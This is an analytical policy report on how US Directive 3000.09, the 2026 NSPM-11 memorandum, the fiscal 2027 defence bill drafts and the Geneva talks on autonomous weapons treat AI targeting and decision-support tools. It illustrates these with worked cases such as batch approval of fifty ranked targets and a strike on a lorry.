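The directive requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It never defines "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

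Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says the standard requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand. A commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy warships are there, and send in a weapon that then finds and attacks them by itself. The commander makes the judgement before launch, as with the submarine sensors in the North Atlantic.

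This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers systems as different as missile defence and armed submarines. But it makes the standard hard to enforce, because an officer accused of using too little judgement can answer that the amount was appropriate to the circumstances. The wording is also mainly about design, and a weapon can allow careful judgement even when a tired crew exercises none, although the services must certify that operators are trained to exercise it.

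### Tests, senior review and waivers

The services must test these weapons against realistic opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt for new instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions off. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work.

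The services must keep the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number. Suppose the Navy decided that a boat may attack the wrong vessel in at most one engagement in 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to be 95% confident that the boat met this standard. At 20 live trials a week, that would take almost three years, and retraining the software could make some of the results obsolete. Simulation, which the directive encourages, is much faster, but it only tests the boat against tricks that the programmers thought of.

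Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, the officials check the legal review, the test results and how the weapon accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target.

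Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided their targets are objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

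Patriot's automatic mode fits the exemption for defending bases. The exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, so Patriot would remain exempt even though its software has misclassified crewed aircraft as missiles. Programme managers must document why a weapon is exempt, and a Pentagon working group can advise on the classification on request.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues would also require a notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, which would be an easy way to stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent.

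The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters most for decision support.

### Four ways to connect software and a boat

Suppose a naval headquarters uses software to rank hostile ships, and its fleet includes an uncrewed boat armed with missiles. The headquarters could connect the software to the boat in several ways.

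| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list: software ranks ships and an officer orders a strike | The officer | Decision support, probably outside the directive | No |
| Chosen ship: the boat attacks a ship its operator picked | The operator | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Direct handoff: the software passes its top-ranked ship to the boat, which attacks | The software | Autonomous weapon | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
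| Batch approval: an officer approves fifty ranked targets with one click | Formally the officer | Semi-autonomous if the click counts as selection | Not if the click counts |

Whether the directive covers software that produces a ranked list of targets depends largely on where the software runs. If it is built into the boat, the directive covers it, because the directive lists cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same code runs on a headquarters server, the Pentagon can treat it as a separate system that is not a weapon, even though the officer sees the same list.

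The boat that attacks a chosen ship is the clearest case, provided it attacks the right one. If the chosen ship disappears behind an island and a similar ship comes out, the boat may attack a ship that nobody chose.

When software hands targets directly to a boat, the boat is not semi-autonomous, even if the developer describes the software as mere advice, because a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an *operator* has selected. The directive also requires a new review when someone turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, and combatant commanders must not make such a change without approval. The change may involve no new hardware. A technician could make it by removing one confirmation step, and the danger is that the people responsible for the review might not find out.

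Batch approval is the hardest to classify because the same click can follow very different amounts of review. One officer may spend a morning going through fifty target files with a lawyer before releasing all the strikes together, while another may approve the list ten seconds after opening it. The record of the click is identical in both cases, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for selecting a target.

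If each target has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are correct is only 8%. On average, two or three will be wrong. If three are wrong and the officer opens five files at random, the officer has only a 28% chance of opening at least one of the three.

The second officer's click is "selection" only in a very loose sense, because the officer can reject any target on the list but has not identified any of them. A sensible test would cover which files the officer opened, what evidence they contained, whether the officer had time to remove a target, and whether the list was final. If the software can replace a ship that leaves the area with the fifty-first on its list, nobody has approved the new target and the arrangement has become a direct handoff.

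### Whether the whole chain is one weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software commanding it may select the target. It proposes extending the definition to "any agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The software chain from sensor to strike would then count as a weapon system in its own right.

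This clarification is useful for a direct handoff because it would prevent two programme offices from separately certifying components that are harmless alone but together form an autonomous weapon. It would also give testers a reason to look for mistakes that arise between components. In the Minab case, testing each tool separately might have missed the reported gap between the tool that held an analyst's note and the target database.

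The proposal changes little for batch approval. The officer who clicks has intervened, at least formally, so the chain still doesn't select and engage targets by itself. A ranked list stays outside the proposed definition for the same reason. However, CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording is far broader than the proposed definition and could include a ranked list, and perhaps a program that decides which battery gets shells.

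Treating everything as one weapon would also make it hard to decide when to retest. If each of Maven's 179 or so data feeds changed once a year, the "weapon" would change about every two days. The directive requires a new senior review only when a change is substantial, but someone would have to judge whether each change qualifies, and other commands may use the same feeds for different weapons.

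A better rule would require testing the whole chain, and would require senior review only for connections that let a target be passed to a weapon without a person's decision. Batch approval needs a separate rule on what the person must examine, because no definition of a weapon can specify that.

The House's draft defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The covered uses include target development and engagement recommendations. The requirement would apply to ranked lists and batch approvals without classifying them as weapons, though the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself.

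### The case for speed and the case for care

Trump's order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for reliable, robust and controllable AI, and for an annual review of the directive.

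The memorandum leaves open whether the Pentagon keeps or drops the human-judgment standard. The new directive must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", a phrase that could fit either choice. The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but not for how much judgment they use before a strike.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written in a January memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CSIS makes a more detailed case. It says that Russia is already using highly autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each attack, and that a single small attack drone can take three to six people to operate and still be lost to jamming. It adds that after Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E in April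 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

The F-15E case is a good argument for uncrewed aircraft but a weak one for loosening the directive, since a remotely piloted aircraft would also have kept the crew out of danger. Jamming is a stronger argument, but a drone that loses its link does not need senior review to attack a target its operator already chose. The review delays only weapons that select their own targets, and neither the memorandum nor CSIS gives an example of a useful weapon that it has delayed.

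Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In a letter released by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American bases or overflights. He also warned that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support tools.

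The Patriot shootdowns, which happened after tests had revealed the software's errors, support the warning about friendly fire. A deliberately provoked incident is more speculative, and Gallego himself asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk. But it is plausible, because an enemy that can fool a weapon with a decoy could also try to make it attack an ally's ship.

A 90-day rewrite could still be careful, since the existing text is short and its weak points are well known. The annual review may be the better part of the order because it would let the Pentagon correct a bad rule after a year, whereas the first two versions were more than ten years apart.

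### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Pentagon can change the directive at any time, but it could not change rules that Congress wrote into law. In June 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers put rules on military autonomy into their drafts of the annual defence bill.

Liang describes the Senate committee's draft as the more detailed. It would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which goes further than requiring weapons to be designed to allow that judgment. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record its target data and logic, which could show whether an officer who approved fifty targets had looked at any of them. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

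The Senate draft would write the existing review process into law, but it doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether they would remain available. The draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that systems work against adaptive enemies. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the law could assign it work that it lacks the staff to do.

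Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar lethal force applied by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline makes this sound like a ban on autonomous weapons. It isn't one, because the Pentagon has always held that an autonomous weapon can meet the standard. Liang notes that the committee even urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. (A separate clause bans AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.)

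Trump's memorandum doesn't order the removal of people from the kill chain. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore overstates the conflict when it describes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly as effectively overriding the memorandum by blocking such removal. If the amendment became law, it would still limit what the Pentagon could put in its new directive. The committee approved the bill containing the amendment by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it.

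The House draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy, but it would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. It is stronger than the Senate draft on tools that only recommend, but weaker on what a system must do. A law that combined the two would cover all four ways of connecting the software and the boat.

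The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two chambers' work, and the House released one the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that some disagreements remained. The June drafts show only what each committee wanted, because negotiators can rewrite or drop committee provisions before a bill becomes law. One section of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels, the kind of boat in the example above.

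The Senate draft also addressed the loss of human skills, with a proposal by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton to study how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills". Such effects have been measured in doctors but not in military staffs, and the study could produce similar measurements for them.

### Oversight when the Pentagon buys software

Because the directive does not always cover recommendation tools, the rules for buying software may be the main check on them. The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a Pentagon team to develop a common method of assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. The method is due in June 2027, and the team must finish assessing the major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues worry about this timetable because companies release new models many times a year.

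They also question the definition of a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000. A specialist tool that 40 analysts use to nominate targets would not, although its mistakes could be more dangerous than those of a chatbot that thousands of people use to draft emails. The number of strikes a tool influences would be a better measure than its number of users.

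The same act requires a security framework for AI suppliers that covers insider threats, tampering and corrupted training data. The Pentagon must weigh these protections against slower development. It is also speeding up how software is written. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Faster coding means more versions to test, so the assessment team's workload could grow before its method is ready.

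### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. By late February the Pentagon had given the company an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). Liang calls the measures the Pentagon took in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent American technology firm.

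The dispute mattered because the law permits a wide range of uses. The directive is department policy, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite without asking Congress. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, the limits on a model therefore loosen whenever the policy does. Anthropic's terms would have stayed the same until both sides agreed to change them.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and the chain of command, not a company's executives, answer for how the country fights. Forces that depend on a model also can't risk losing it during a war. Trump's June memorandum turned this into policy by requiring that no company be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops rely on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. CSIS would go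 further and have the military own the software that coordinates its drones.

But a company that can switch off a model during a battle is different from one that declines a certain use before signing the contract. The Pentagon can plan around a known limit or buy from another company. Its ability to buy elsewhere also weakens any restraint that depends on suppliers. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, so one company's refusal may only change whose model the Pentagon uses. A limit set by Congress would apply to every supplier.

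Anthropic's condition on weapons would also have left much of this field unrestricted. Under the directive's definitions, a language model that sorts targets for an officer isn't part of a fully autonomous weapon. Claude reportedly did this kind of work in Maven. If a model helped assemble the list of fifty targets, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't clearly apply.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

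On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had put one manager in charge of buying offensive and defensive uncrewed systems.

Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule and reports it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Congress must authorise a full combatant command. The memo's two signatories write that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

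The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which usually means powers such as buying equipment and training people. The services are also due to create career fields for robotics. For uncrewed platforms, this will probably lead to common purchases, common training and software that works across services. A Navy boat could then receive a target from an Army drone without a special connection. This would solve a problem CSIS describes, in which each service builds its own version of the same network.

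Easier connections also make it easier to create direct handoffs. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for design, testing and legal review. A new command with similar powers should have the same duties, and the rewritten directive could name it. Otherwise, the headquarters with the most reason to field drones quickly might argue that another organisation had to submit them for review.

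It is also not settled who would order an attack. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft described a robotics command that would employ its forces "through other combatant commands". Under that model, a regional commander would still choose the targets, much as regional commanders now direct ships built and crewed by the Navy. Liang describes the draft as mandating the robotics command, but the committee's own summary describes it as "permitting" one.

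With software, however, some choices come earlier. Suppose the new Autonomous Warfare Command buys the boat and sets its default threshold for identifying a hostile ship. Central Command supplies a ranked list from Maven, and an officer there approves fifty targets at once. The boat then sinks a fishing vessel. Central Command gave the order, but its officer may not have known the threshold. The House draft would require the Pentagon to identify who authorised, supervised and could have stopped the attack. It would also need to record who set the threshold, and whether the regional commander had the power to change it.

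## The Geneva talks and national standards for human judgement

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US military. Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in September 2026 they agreed on a draft text. In November they did not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it. The draft covers only systems that can select a target without a person, so it leaves out most decision-support tools. British and NATO policies cover these tools, but those policies are not treaties.

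### How the weapons convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its main text sets general rules, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the countries that have accepted it. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the convention's 128 parties include all the major military powers.

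The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal the other 127 want. Governments can avoid this by negotiating elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Consensus makes strong rules unlikely, though the countries that build most of the weapons will have at least accepted any rule that passes.

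A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its latest task was to write "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that may or may not be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the work in a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a non-binding final report on 4 September 2026.

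### Which decision-support tools the draft covers

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", which must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines this wording in detail.

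Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding of the description, according to a United Nations transcript. A system falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked a particular enemy formation for it to attack, because that formation is a "specific group of targets". A system falls inside the description if they name only a class of target, such as tanks, and the system determines which objects to attack. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction.

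The two texts differ over software on a separate computer, such as a headquarters server. The Pentagon can treat that software as outside the weapon. Under the Geneva text, a server that picks a ship and sends its position to a missile boat would probably form one system with the boat, because the two are "operating together".

Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean those a weapon needs to work. A missile battery can use data from a weather station but can also fire without it, so the old wording left the station out. In den Bosch told the group that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari has good reason to doubt this, because in a network the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can list the system's parts in advance.

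The table applies the Geneva description to several ways of using target-ranking software with an armed uncrewed boat.

| Arrangement | Does the Geneva text cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software ranks ships and an officer chooses one for the boat to attack | No |
| An officer names a class of ship, and the boat finds and attacks examples | Yes |
| Headquarters software passes its top-ranked ship straight to the boat | Probably |
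| An officer approves fifty ranked ships with one click | Unclear, because the officer may not have "determined" the targets |
| Analysts identify fifty hostile ships, and software picks which ones to attack | Possibly not |

The arrangement in which people identify the ships and software chooses among them reflects a delegation's objection recorded in another United Nations transcript. The description lists identifying, selecting and engaging together, so a government could argue that a system that does only two of the three is exempt. It could also argue that the analysts' fifty ships are a "specific group". Either argument would let software decide which ships to sink.

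The reference to what a system is "capable of" causes a different problem. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to earlier talks, gives the example of a tank-recognising missile, which US practice classifies by how the operator uses it. According to in den Bosch, the Geneva description depends on what the system can do, not on its purpose. The missile therefore seems to fit the description while in storage but to fall outside it when an operator chooses a specific tank.

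### Human judgement, control and automation bias

The final report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons it covers are used lawfully. A December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Moving "human" away from "control" could help a government argue that a machine may do some of the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

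Under the December draft, governments should maintain control by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and there should be a way to deactivate it. In den Bosch said the final report also specifies how people exercise control, though Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

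Some of the December provisions would also suit decision-support tools. Under these provisions, governments should test systems in realistic conditions, give operators displays they can understand, and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". The draft did not define automation bias or include a way to measure it, so a government could claim to have complied after a one-hour lecture. The clause probably survived in some form, because in den Bosch said the final text keeps a broad range of measures to reduce risk.

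Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other provisions that were cut from the text, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and the mention of ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the countries that insisted on weakening the text. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on the last day of the talks that the two countries' opposition had put any agreement in doubt.

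Governments that accepted the report still disagree about whether it adds anything to existing law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that its references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the countries that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The main proposal was to negotiate one by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.

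Published counts of support differ because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of starting negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55% of its members. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the coalition counted 130 supporters worldwide.

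Russia argued that the laws of war already govern these weapons. It had told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each country should decide how to exercise human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms and, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

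Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate was weakened on the last night. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and some of these details come from corridor conversations, but other reports agree on the result.

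The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any one country can still block a binding protocol. Even a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect only six months after 20 countries had accepted it.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The group's new mandate does go further than its previous one, which was only to list elements of the agreement, because the group must now write the agreement itself. But the majority didn't get the commitment to binding rules it wanted. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports humanitarian groups' warning that military AI is advancing far faster than the diplomacy.

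### Standards that already cover decision support

For now, an officer who receives a machine's recommendation has to look to the laws of war and to national or alliance policy. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American, British and NATO standards and calls them "siblings" because the same law underlies them all.

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". It covers AI across British defence, so it applies to a program that ranks targets even if the program isn't a weapon. The ministry can revise it without Parliament's approval, much as the Pentagon can revise its directive.

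NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also include explainability and traceability, which negotiators cut from the Geneva text. The United States accepted both terms at NATO. It may have found them easier to accept in a political commitment among allies than in a text that could become law.

The United States initiated the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries had endorsed by the end of 2024. It covers military AI generally and is more specific about users than the other standards, because endorsing governments promise to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

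Support for voluntary pledges may be falling. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a separate series of international summits on military AI. More than 60 countries signed the 2024 summit's document, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons and has also made recommendations on decision-support tools. It wants these tools to help people make the judgements the law requires, not to replace those judgements. Users therefore need enough time, an understanding of how the tool can fail, and other information to check its output against.

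| Standard | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | What would a commander do differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Yes, within British defence, but not as international law | British staff who develop, buy or use AI | Use a tool only for tasks with suitable human oversight in place |
| NATO principles | No, they are a political commitment | NATO and its member countries | Know who is responsible, and stop using a tool that behaves unexpectedly |
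| Political Declaration | No | Governments that endorse it | Train on the tool's limits before approving its recommendations |
| Red Cross recommendations | No | Governments and armed forces | Check the recommendation against other information, and take more time if possible |

### One approval under each standard

The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's software, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. A variation on this case shows where the standards differ.

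Suppose a British officer in a NATO headquarters must decide whether an uncrewed aircraft should bomb a lorry. American software labels the lorry a rocket launcher with a score of 0.94. The only picture is four hours old, and the supplier updated the software last week, after the officer's training. The aircraft is five minutes from the lorry and has a working camera.

The Geneva text wouldn't apply, because the officer would be choosing a specific lorry. Under the US directive, the aircraft would be semi-autonomous, and its designers would have had to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither text settles whether 90 seconds and an old picture are enough.

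Under JSP 936, British officers shouldn't be relying on this American tool if the ministry never assessed, before that night, how they should oversee it. The NATO principles would probably allow the strike if the officer is clearly responsible and someone can later trace how the software produced its label. Training is the weak point under the Political Declaration, because the officer hasn't learned how the new version fails.

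The Red Cross's recommendations are the strictest here. They favour waiting five minutes for the aircraft's camera to show whether the lorry carries rockets. The laws of war may well require the same, because the camera is already on its way and using it is a feasible way to verify the target. If the lorry were about to fire on a crowded base, five minutes might be too long, and the officer would have a stronger case for acting on the score.

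Suppose the lorry drives away before the aircraft arrives, and the officer authorises the aircraft to attack any rocket launcher it finds within five kilometres. The Geneva text now applies because the officer has named a class of target, and so do any limits the text sets on area, duration and the number of attacks. The aircraft would also need a senior review under the US directive, unless an exemption or waiver applied. The other four standards raise much the same concerns as before, because they cover AI whether or not it selects the target.

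None of the standards sets an acceptable error rate, so the officer can't learn from them whether a score of 0.94 is high enough.

The Cove suggests procedures that a unit could adopt without new policy. The operator would read out the score, the software version and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve the riskier strikes. The legal adviser would work through five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The questions are good, but 30 seconds allows only six seconds for each. The officer in the lorry case would need permission to let the 90 seconds run out.

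### Whether a treaty should cover decision support

The lorry case illustrates the main argument for extending treaty rules. The Geneva text would cover a well-tested aircraft that searches an empty desert for launchers, but not an officer who approves a lorry as a target every 90 seconds in a crowded town. The reported uses of Lavender and Maven also fall outside the text as long as an officer's approval counts as choosing the target. A treaty that regulates only autonomous weapons could even encourage armed forces to add a confirmation button without giving officers enough time to assess each target.

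Some campaigners and researchers want diplomats to look beyond weapons. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already in use. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, warned that governments may be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

Opponents reply that existing law governs human decisions. An officer who approves a strike has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution whether the recommendation came from software or a person.

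This reply is correct about the officer's duties but less convincing about the people who built, bought and configured the software. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes a program that only recommends targets. The Cove reports a further debate about whether such a program needs another review each time its developers retrain it. A treaty could settle both questions without changing the officer's legal duties.

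The other objection is that decision support is too broad a category to regulate. It includes maps, ammunition tables and weather forecasts, all of which can influence a strike. The "operating together" wording already raises this problem for autonomous weapons, and a treaty covering every military tool that informs a decision would be unworkable.

A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes particular people or objects for attack, which would exempt weather forecasts and ammunition tables. It could require testing in current conditions, a check that doesn't depend on the same data as the software, and a record of what the officer looked at.

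Even that boundary would be hard to enforce, as the case of Lavender shows. The Israeli military calls it a database that officers consult, while +972 Magazine's sources describe a program that marked people for attack. Whether a rule about software that "proposes" targets applied to a system would depend on how officers used the results, which foreign governments can't observe. Records of that use would help a country's own investigators and courts if the military kept them and handed them over.

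The expert group's new mandate concerns only lethal autonomous weapons. Extending it to decision support would take another consensus decision, which Russia or the United States could block.
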